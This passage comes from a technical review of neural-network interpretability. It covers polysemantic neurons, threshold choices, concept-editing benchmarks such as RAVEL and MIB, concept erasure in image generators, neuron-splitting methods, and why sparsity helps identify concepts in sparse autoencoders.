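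They also tried a broader correction, which removes directions from activation space instead of adjusting neurons. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's mean activations from the word's, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions lowered the average ratio in GPT-2 from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 reversed the result, so that synonyms overlapped more than two senses of one word did. If the test used the same words, this reversal was almost inevitable, because 62 differences span at most 62 directions and removing 50 of them erases most of what set the words apart from their synonyms. The appendix also reports that overlap rose for two senses of a word and fell for synonyms, but that would have widened the gap, so the signs are probably swapped.

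Shared words increase overlap, but nobody has shown that they account for most polysemantic neurons. They also can't explain overlap between different words, such as the correlation with human ratings that Fedzechkina and colleagues found. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) compared the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in different languages and found that any two languages had a sixth of them in common. Two random sets of 500 would share that many on average only if the model had about 3,000 neurons, and language models usually have many more. Similar words in related languages may account for part of this overlap.

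### Whether a word is itself a concept

People can name the word "bank" and label sentences that contain it, so it meets the definition of a concept used so far. A neuron that detects the word responds to one concept, and looks polysemantic only if the list of concepts includes financial banks and riverbanks but not the word itself. Representing words as well as meanings is useful for language models, since they have to repeat names, spell and rhyme. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense probably hold a useful representation of it before the model has determined its meaning, but they object to counting those neurons as evidence of superposition.

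The objection is right on this point, because a neuron that detects one word is not evidence that the network has packed unrelated concepts together. The network could still have superposition, since it could store many word detectors along overlapping directions. And for someone who wants to remove the concept of lenders from a model but keep riversides, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" is still shared.

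Including neurons that respond to the word itself can even reverse the result. In the Python constructs that Wilam studied, a shared role produced more overlap than a shared token. Much of the difference from the "bank" result probably comes from the measurement, because Wilam's comparison programs cancel out neurons that detect only the token, whereas the cosine similarities for "bank" include them.

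Other comparison sets can hide sharing in a similar way. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) looked for units selective for personality traits in language models, kept the top 10% for each trait, and found far less overlap between traits than expected by chance. Such low overlap can reflect real separation, but it can also arise if each trait's comparison sentences describe the other traits, because a unit that responds to two traits then scores lower for both.

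### Where to set the threshold

Even with the same inputs, one neuron can count as shared or not depending on the threshold. In this invented example, a neuron has the following activations on five pictures of each concept:

| Concept | Activations | Above 1 | Above 3 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9, 8, 7, 5, 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sofa | 5, 4, 4, 2, 0 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
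| Beach | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Suppose the neuron counts as responding to a concept if its activation exceeds a threshold on more than half of that concept's pictures. With a threshold of 1, dogs, sofas and beaches share the neuron. With a threshold of 3, only dogs and sofas do, and with a threshold of 6, only dogs do. The required proportion matters too. If the activation must exceed 3 on at least 80% of the pictures, the neuron again responds only to dogs.

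Real neurons behave like this because different concepts often activate the same neuron to different degrees, as Haider and colleagues found. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured how much the result can change in an image network. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. Earlier work that looked only at the strongest activations had classed 31% of neurons as responding to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range and found that about 85% did. One neuron's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

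Some of that increase probably reflects the method. In untrained networks, the method gave every range labels such as "black or blue or grey", so it evidently produces such labels when activations are random. In the trained network, 93% of neurons had such a label in the lowest range. The total depends on whether these labels count as separate concepts, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements of relatedness are subjective. A low threshold can therefore exaggerate sharing, while a high one can miss real responses of moderate strength.

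The choice of threshold matters less when neurons fall into clear groups. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features. It counts the neuron as having a single meaning if the result is above 0.999, a threshold it calls arbitrary. In the network it plots, many neurons score exactly 1, so a slightly different threshold would barely change the count.

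### How many examples and neurons to keep

Researchers often keep a fixed number of the strongest examples for each neuron instead of setting a threshold. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores neurons by how clearly their 50 strongest image patches split into distinct, nameable groups. When only 40 patches were kept, the new ranking of neurons correlated with the original at only 0.42. With 10 patches, the correlation was about 0.21. A score that changes this much can't reliably identify which neurons are polysemantic, although the paper calls the ranking robust.

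Gupta and Kumar's check against chance is also flawed. They compare how the patches group in the original data with how they group in randomly rotated copies. Rotation preserves every distance between points, so the copies contain the same groups and can't show how much grouping would occur by chance.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than counts of polysemantic neurons. In audio networks, *AND* (2024) found that the percentage of polysemantic neurons changed with both the threshold and the number of examples, but the trends across networks stayed the same.

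The number of neurons kept for each concept affects overlap in a similar way. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and two concepts have the same ten strongest neurons but otherwise unrelated rankings. If a researcher keeps the top 10, the overlap is 100%, compared with 1% expected by chance. With the top 100, it falls to about 18%, compared with 10% by chance. If instead the strongest neurons differed but the weaker ones coincided, overlap would be low with the top 10 and higher with the top 100.

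Some rules for choosing neurons also produce a high overlap by themselves. As a second measure, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the Jaccard index of the neurons active in each sentence, counting a neuron as active if the size of its activation exceeds the sentence's median. This makes half of the neurons active in any given sentence, so even unrelated sentences have an expected index of one third. Fedzechkina and colleagues selected neurons by a quality score, which avoids a fixed set size but still requires choosing a cut-off. *ExpertLens* (2025) uses the same score and tries cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9.

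### What the test inputs have in common

In the invented example, the three sofa pictures with activations of 4 or more might also have a dog in them. The neuron would then respond only to dogs, but a test that labels whole pictures would count it as shared with sofas. Marking the pixels of each object only partly solves this problem. La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron's weaker activations often cover the area around the object that its strongest activations cover, so lowering the threshold adds neighbouring objects to the list of concepts. Testing the neuron on pictures of sofas without dogs, and of dogs without sofas, would show whether it responds to both or only to dogs.

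Some concepts are also too rare in a collection to be chosen as a neuron's label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with pictures from ADE20K and once with pictures from Pascal. Sixty neurons got very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Combining the two lists would make pool tables and horses appear to share the neuron, although a label from one collection usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

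Researchers can write text inputs from templates or take them from natural sources. A template keeps everything around the concept fixed, so any neuron that responds to the template itself will seem to respond to the concept, and two concepts tested in the same template may appear to share that neuron. Natural text varies more, but some concepts usually occur together in it, so a neuron that responds to only one of them may appear to respond to both.

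The programs that Wilam generated were meant to avoid both problems, but the result still depended on the mixture of surrounding code. Reweighting that mixture changed a typical construct's neuron scores 2.3 times as much as drawing new programs from the same mixture did. For the `for` loop, 49% of the neurons were also sensitive to program length, partly because the method compares each activation with ordinary activations at similar positions. Two constructs tested in programs of different lengths could therefore seem to share more or fewer neurons than they do.

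## Whether one concept can be changed without changing another

Editing one concept may also change another, even if a flat boundary can separate them. Test results so far are mixed. Masking one topic's range of activations in Llama also harmed the other topics, but replacing GPT-2's neurons for one sense of a word could leave the other sense almost unchanged.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The last column gives a test that can support each one:

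| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | A probe that beats chance |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers its value to within a tolerance | A probe with a small error on new inputs |
| 3. Identification | The recovered direction is the one that stores the feature, apart from sign and scale | Comparison with known directions in a toy network |
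| 4. Functional substitution | Rebuilding the activations from the features preserves the model's behaviour | Running the model on an autoencoder's reconstructions |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation or steering |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | Predicting new interventions in advance |

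A claim can hold at one level of analysis and fail at another. A decoder can read a feature accurately without identifying the direction that stores it, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's outputs without reproducing how the model computes them.

None of the levels requires an edit to leave other concepts unchanged. If pushing one latent makes a text both more positive and more scientific, the result could support a level-five claim about sentiment and another about science. Even a complete level-six explanation might predict that the two always change together. Researchers therefore need to test independence separately, by changing one concept and measuring several.

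### Latents that look separate until someone steers them

*From Isolation to Entanglement* describes such a test on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. Most latents predicted only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over many latents.

They then steered the latent that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", and used probes on the last layer to measure how much this changed every value. A latent's selectivity is the size of the change in its target value divided by the total size of the changes in the other concepts' values. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder.

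One of Gemma's autoencoders scored 0.45, which means the side effects added up to 2.2 times the intended effect. But that total is spread over seven to nine other values, so each moved on average about a quarter to a third as far as the target. The individual side effects are therefore milder than the score suggests. The researchers also set each latent to five times its highest value in the training data, which may disturb concepts that a normal change would not.

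The effect of steering two latents together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more). This rules out interactions between latents as the cause of the side effects. Suppose one latent raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, as predicted, even though each latent changes both concepts and so isn't selective.

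### Why co-occurring labels entangle directions

Side effects can also come from the pictures or sentences that researchers use to find a direction. Erogullari and colleagues use a version of the concept activation vector that, for a yes-or-no label, points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Suppose that a layer stores "beard" along (1, 0) and "necktie" along (0, 1), and that 100 photographs have these labels:

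| | Necktie | No necktie |
|---|---|---|
| **Beard** | 12 | 8 |
| **No beard** | 8 | 72 |

In the photographs, 60% of the bearded men and 10% of the other people wear a necktie, so the average activations are (1, 0.6) for bearded faces and (0, 0.1) for the others. The difference, (1, 0.5), is the direction for "beard". The same calculation gives (0.5, 1) for "necktie". The layer stores the two concepts at right angles, so the cosine similarity of 0.8 between these directions comes entirely from the choice of photographs.

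The direction (1, 0.5) still detects beards perfectly. Readings along it are 1 or 1.5 for bearded faces and 0 or 0.5 for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.75 separates them. But adding this direction to the activations adds half a unit of necktie for each unit of beard. A classifier trained on these activations could avoid this problem by learning (1, 0) instead. If the activations were noisier, though, using neckties as evidence of beards would make the classifier more accurate.

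### Pushing the directions apart

To separate such directions, Erogullari and colleagues fit them together and add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term measures how well each direction fits its own concept. The rows of *C* are the directions, scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ is a table of their cosine similarities. The identity matrix *I* is the table for perpendicular directions. The penalty adds up the squared differences between the two tables, and α sets its weight. The beard and necktie directions have a penalty of 2 × 0.8², or 1.28.

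They tested this on two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds, and the researchers created a correlation by giving the same tail to 70% of the birds with a certain beak.

Before the extra training, the CelebA directions formed two blocks of similar directions, one for attributes common in men and one for attributes common in women. Afterwards, their similarity matrix was close to the identity matrix. The directions still ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it nearly as well as before. Ranking improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". With a very large α, the rankings became much worse.

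Perpendicular directions don't by themselves show that concepts are separated, because a layer with far more than 40 neurons always contains 40 of them. They can also mix concepts. In the example with beards, the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) have no penalty, but adding the first also adds some necktie, and adding the second removes some beard. The results of editing with the directions are better evidence.

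Erogullari and colleagues tried both inserting and removing a concept. To insert "necktie", they added either its original direction or the perpendicular version inside an image generator. The original also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the perpendicular version mostly added only the necktie. They show this in selected images but do not count how often it happened.

To test removal, the researchers stamped a date on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair, so that it learned to rely on the stamp. They also pasted a white box onto half of the stamped pictures and 10% of the rest. Subtracting the original "timestamp" direction helped slightly on a test set where every face had a stamp, but substantially reduced accuracy on clean faces. Subtracting the perpendicular direction worked well on both sets. The original direction probably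 included some blond hair, since stamps and blond hair often occurred together, so subtracting it would also remove information the network needed for its task.

### When concepts really do depend on each other

A timestamp and a white box can each appear without the other, so separating their directions corrects a mistake. But some CelebA labels depend on each other, such as "no beard" and "goatee". Giving someone a goatee ought to change whether they have a beard, so it makes no sense to use perpendicular directions, which would add the goatee while leaving "no beard" unchanged.

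"Young" may have lost accuracy for a similar reason. The other labels include "gray hair", "bald" and "receding hairline", which are some of the best evidence of age. If the direction for "young" can't overlap with the directions for these labels, it can't use much of that evidence. Erogullari and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their method allows a weaker penalty for chosen pairs, but the user has to know in advance which pairs need it.

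### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested separation on facts that a language model recalls. Their benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test whether a method has found the model's representation of "continent", they proceed as follows:

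1. Give the model a sentence about Tokyo and record its activations, $h'$.
2. Give it "Paris is in the continent of" and stop at the activations for "Paris", $h$.
3. Replace only the part that the method has identified as "continent" with Tokyo's version. If the rows of *R* are the perpendicular directions that make up this part, the new activations are

$$h + R^\top(Rh' - Rh).$$

4. Let the model finish. It should now answer "Asia".
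5. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score is their average. This test is gentler than setting a latent to five times its maximum because the new values come from a real input. It supports claims at level five and partly tests level six, because the cities or prompts it uses are new to the method.

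Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta. These are the scores on new cities and other entities:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Replace all the activations | 40.5% |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% |
| Selected neurons, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% |
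| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other attributes (MDAS) | 60.1% |

During training, DAS makes such replacements and adjusts a set of directions until the model gives the desired answer. It outperforms selected neurons, which supports the view that concepts are easier to separate in combinations of many neurons.

These scores are less impressive than they look, however, because a method that changed nothing would get about 50% if the model already answered every prompt correctly. Its Iso score would be perfect and its Cause score would be zero. The autoencoder and the probe did no better than this baseline. MDAS reached 65.6% on new prompts about familiar entities.

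Results also varied widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. When DAS changed a city's continent, it also changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS largely prevented this, which suggests that the model can separate the two attributes and that DAS had found a poor set of directions. But no method separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs.

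### Results since RAVEL

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included three of the city attributes in a broader benchmark. They tested two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each method's best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85, 83 | 67, 64 | 70, 70 |
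| Selected neurons | 71, 80 | 65, 59 | 58, 64 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 72, 72 | 56, 57 | 59, 57 |
| Replace all the activations | 62, 62 | 57, 53 | 56, 57 |

Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the edit targets, so making no edit would again score about 50%, or more if the two cities share the attribute. Continents are clearly easier to isolate than countries. For countries, using latents worked about as well as replacing everything.

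Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. In experiments on Gemma by Fereidouni and colleagues, however, some methods removed a concept more precisely from latents than from neurons. Those methods scaled activations down, while Mueller and colleagues trained a selection of neurons or latents to produce the right answers. Whether latents help evidently depends on how one chooses and edits them.

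Later methods use more powerful tools and have better reported results. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" and picks the tokens and directions to edit. They report the best results on RAVEL for Llama3-8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the MIB benchmark, methods that used nonlinear functions improved substantially on earlier ones. Some earlier methods may therefore have failed to separate concepts because they searched only flat subspaces.

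More powerful methods can also score well without finding separate representations. For example, a network that receives both the attribute to change and the question in the prompt could learn to edit only when the two match. Sun and colleagues mask the prompt to prevent this kind of shortcut, and they discuss the wider risk that a method adds new information to a model instead of finding what is already there.

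Progress with sparse autoencoders is harder to judge. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a RAVEL score of 0.62 for its design, well above those of comparable autoencoders. *C2R* (2026) introduces a training constraint that reduces some other faults of autoencoders, but its RAVEL score is about the same as the baseline's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the standard RAVEL data for autoencoders are specific to Gemma-2-2B, so these scores can't be compared directly with results for Llama. MDAS is still in use. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language from the other five attributes.

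### Removing a concept from an image generator

In September 2026, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argued in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some concepts cannot be removed cleanly by any method. They studied text-to-image models, mainly Stable Diffusion v1.4. Developers may want such a model to stop drawing horses, for example, but still draw donkeys.

Wang and colleagues define a concept's region by the pictures the model produces. They record one layer's average activations halfway through drawing, and the region for "horse" consists of the activations for all prompts that lead to a picture of a horse. They then widen each region by a fixed radius. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's widened region that other concepts' widened regions also cover:

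$$\kappa = \frac{\text{volume of the target's region shared with other concepts}}{\text{volume of the target's region}}.$$

In practice they estimate it as the share of target samples that lie close to a sample from a neighbouring concept. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

Their theorem links κ to the damage that removal causes. Let ε be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and let γ be the allowed average movement of the activations for other concepts' prompts. The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, a small movement in activations can change the chance of drawing a concept by only a limited amount, at most *L* times the distance moved. To reduce the chance of a horse from 1 to ε, an edit must therefore move the activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Second, an edit that removes horses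 must move every prompt whose activations lie in the horse region by some minimum distance. If other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, the argument goes, their activations must move too:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

With the same *L*, removing horses completely would have to disturb other concepts three times as much as removing castles. Allowing horses to appear half the time would halve the minimum disturbance.

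The step from overlap to damage is the weak point. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, but γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. If there are 100 other concepts and only donkeys overlap with horses, donkeys could cover 80% of the horse region and still account for only 1% of the other prompts. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, which would have to link κ to γ. The bound is more plausible for a concept's close neighbours than for everything else the model can draw.

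The second main assumption also excludes the most promising kind of edit. A donkey prompt may look like a horse prompt in one layer but not in another, and an edit that used this difference could remove the horse concept without affecting the donkey concept. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on six existing removal methods, which shows how current methods behave but can't rule out a better one.

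Their experiments do show a trade-off among current methods. They tested thirteen on the five targets. The table gives six of them, with averages in percent. "Direct prompts" name the target, and "indirect prompts" only hint at it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack":

| Method | Target gone, direct prompts | Target still drawn, indirect prompts | Neighbours drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
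| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method both removed the target from more than 90% of the pictures for direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. But methods that removed the target about equally well differed greatly in how much they damaged its neighbours. SLD left fewer traces of the target than STEREO on indirect prompts and preserved more than three times as many neighbours, so most of STEREO's damage to them was avoidable.

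STEREO provides the clearest link between damage and κ. Its success at drawing neighbouring concepts fell steadily from 32.0% when the target was castles to 1.8% when it was dogs. Four of those five targets are animals with similar values of κ, so the study added a snake, a fish, a tree, a butterfly and a car. Across these, preservation, averaged over four methods, fell as predicted but only slightly, from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

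κ also depends on when one measures it. For castles, it is 0.77 after 10 of the 50 drawing steps and 0.27 halfway through, though the ranking of the concepts stays similar. In SDXL, a newer model, one removal method again did more damage where κ was higher, but the test covered only three concepts. In FLUX, which has a different architecture, the same method damaged neighbouring concepts much more than unrelated ones, but κ could not be measured reliably.

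A more basic problem is that some neighbours are examples of the target concept. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. Mares alone give horses a κ of 0.78, and all seven neighbours together raise it only to 0.81. Complete removal is defined as no prompt producing a dog, so dogs have not been removed from a model that still draws labradors. The neighbours of "castle", such as palaces and fortresses, are mostly separate things. Part of the apparent effect of κ may therefore come from counting examples of the target as its neighbours. A fairer test would use neighbours that are not examples of the target, such as donkeys for horses.

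### What a failed separation shows

When an edit meant to change one concept also changes another, the method may be poor, which calls for a better one. The network may instead handle both concepts with the same mechanism, in which case separating them requires changing the network. Or one concept may depend on the other in the world, in which case the edit did what it should.

A poor method is the easiest cause of failed separation to recognise, because a better method succeeds. MDAS left time zones unchanged where DAS did not, and using perpendicular directions removed a timestamp without the same damage. Failure is harder to interpret when no method has succeeded. Five methods failed to separate latitude from longitude, but all five were applied to the same token and used either single neurons or flat subspaces, so a different approach might still separate them.

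Latitude and longitude are still the best candidate for a shared mechanism. It is hard to predict a city's longitude from its latitude, so any link between them in the model is unlikely to come from a dependence in the world. But both are numbers of the same kind, and the model may use the same neurons to produce them.

A city's country usually determines its language. If a model infers the language from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL would count that as a failure, even though the method would have found exactly the representation of country that the model uses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be fully separable in the model, and regard this as information about how the model organises knowledge.

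Pairs of cities in the same country could help distinguish these possibilities. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but people mainly speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. Replacing the model's representation of Geneva's country with that of Zurich's should change nothing. If the model then answers that people in Geneva speak German, the representation also contains the language, and the method has failed to separate the two. If the model still answers French after that replacement but answers Japanese after a replacement from Tokyo, it is probably deriving the language from the country, and we shouldn't expect a better set of directions to prevent that.

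## Whether mixed neurons can be unmixed, and in only one way

The editing experiments depended on which directions a method found, and this differed between methods. In the rotated layer with beds and lamps, turning the axes back by 45 degrees gives each concept its own coordinate again, but choosing that angle requires knowing where the two concepts lie. In a trained network, researchers have to work out where the concepts lie, and several descriptions may fit the same activations equally well.

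### Sorting a neuron's strongest inputs

One approach is to take a mixed neuron and sort the inputs that activate it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* applies this to a late layer of InceptionV3 with 2,048 neurons, using 130 pictures from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

1. Average each neuron's activations over all positions in a picture, so that every picture becomes one point. Keep the 100 pictures that activate the chosen neuron most.
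2. Measure the distances between these points using all 2,048 neurons. Keep merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a chosen threshold.
3. Sort the pictures again into that number of groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Discard outliers and any group with fewer than five pictures.
4. Average the activations in each group and scale the result to length 1. This is the group's concept vector.

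Neuron 35 activated for apples, sports and three pictures with a net-like pattern. The method discarded the net-like pictures because there were too few of them, and produced two directions based on 52 of the 100 pictures. Neuron 1 activated for underwater scenes. The method split these into general underwater scenes and scuba divers at one threshold, but did not split them at a higher one. The number of concepts it finds in a neuron therefore depends partly on the threshold the user chooses.

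Eight people looked at pictures for one concept vector plus an intruder from another. They picked out the intruder every time and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The groups are evidently coherent, but the test was easy because the method had already placed the two sets of pictures far apart. The pictures also had much higher readings along their concept vector than along the neuron's axis, which was bound to happen because the average of a group of points is the direction that gives the group its highest average reading.

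### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces a neuron with several subunits whose outputs add up to its original value, whereas concept vectors leave the neuron unchanged. The method also starts with the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, but it groups them by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to that activation. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target neuron. If dogs and violins activate the target through different earlier neurons, their contributions will form separate clusters.

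Suppose the target neuron has weights of 2, 3 and 1 from three earlier neurons. Dogs activate the first and third of these, violins the second and third, each at a strength of 1. The contributions are (2, 0, 1) for dogs and (0, 3, 1) for violins. The method gives the first weight to a "dog" subunit and the second to a "violin" subunit. If neither cluster clearly dominates the third weight, it divides that weight equally:

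| | Weights | Output for a dog | Output for a violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| "Dog" subunit | 2, 0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Violin" subunit | 0, 3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the network's outputs don't change. Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2, an image network, and compared it with several sparse autoencoders. In the table, coherence measures the similarity among the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on all inputs, including those that activate it only weakly.

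| | Coherence | Prediction score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE's lead in coherence is clear, but its lead in prediction is only about 1.1 points, and its prediction score had a standard deviation of 0.85 between runs. When vision-language models judged the strongest inputs, they ranked DUNE second, behind an older method called Semi-NMF. DUNE also read the 3,072 numbers that enter the layer, while the autoencoders read only the 768 that leave it. The larger input can't fully explain DUNE's lead in coherence, since a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that reads the same 3,072 numbers,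 scored only 35.8 for coherence.

The method needs no training and runs about as fast as a standard autoencoder (436 milliseconds per batch, compared with 408 to 416). In a captioning model, suppressing the subunits for a concept such as "cake" removed that concept from captions and kept more of the other concepts than editing neurons or autoencoder latents did. The drawbacks are that subunits of different neurons can duplicate one another and that most subunits are active on most inputs.

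An exact sum does not show that the split is correct. Any division of the weights 2, 3 and 1 that adds up to the original would preserve the network just as well, even one that left both subunits responding to a mixture of dogs and violins. The evidence for this particular split comes from the clusters, which depend on the chosen pictures and clustering method. Even after the split, later layers receive only the sum.

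### Why the data alone do not settle the description

Many descriptions can fit the same data, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They consider a method that sees only pictures generated from independent factors, such as an object's size and position. They proved that two or more independent factors with any continuous distribution can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, but the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old.

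For two factors that are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, one such recoding converts each value to the matching point of a normal distribution, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back:

| Original factors | As normal values | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |

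Changing one original factor changes both new ones. But the new factors are still independent and each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, because rotating two independent normal variables of equal variance produces two more such variables. A program that draws pictures from the original factors could take the new ones instead, undo the recoding, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that separates the original factors must therefore mix the new ones, and the pictures don't show which set is the real one.

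Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings of each, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem rules out a method that would work for every possible source of data, but not one that works for the sources that exist. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes the same point, noting that some models may naturally settle on the solution that disentangles the true factors. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that no labels are available, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. It also allows any recoding, including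 nonlinear ones. If the factors combine only by addition and are not normally distributed, Comon (1994) showed that the data can identify them.

Besides analyzing data, people who study a trained network can inspect its weights and change its activations. They also know that a function like ReLU sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions, but this doesn't show that each axis represents a concept.

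### Sparsity as the extra assumption

A sparse autoencoder makes two assumptions of the kind the theorem calls for. It treats activations as a sum of directions, and it assumes that only a few of them contribute to any one input. For activations *x*, it computes latents *z* and an approximation $\hat{x}$,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

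and training reduces

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The first term of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The second adds up the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. Some versions replace this penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* latents with the largest activations. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents for 2,304 neurons, and between 80 and 320 of those latents are active for an average token.

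The penalty is what selects a set of directions. In the rotated layer with beds and lamps, the following three sets all reproduce the activations exactly, and every direction has length 1. (The first needs an additional latent for negative values of the first neuron.)

| Picture | Penalty with the neurons' axes | Penalty with "bed" and "lamp" | Penalty with "bed", "lamp" and "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
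| Bed only | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp only | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

If bed-only and lamp-only pictures are equally common, "bed" and "lamp" have a lower penalty than the neurons' axes as long as pictures of both are less than 1.41 times as common as pictures of a bed alone. Sparsity therefore selects the right rotation for concepts that mostly appear separately. But the third set has a lower penalty than the second whenever both objects appear, and the same penalty otherwise. An autoencoder with a spare latent can reduce its loss by using it for the combination, and its "bed" latent will then not activate for any room that also has a lamp.

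### Evidence that latents find real concepts

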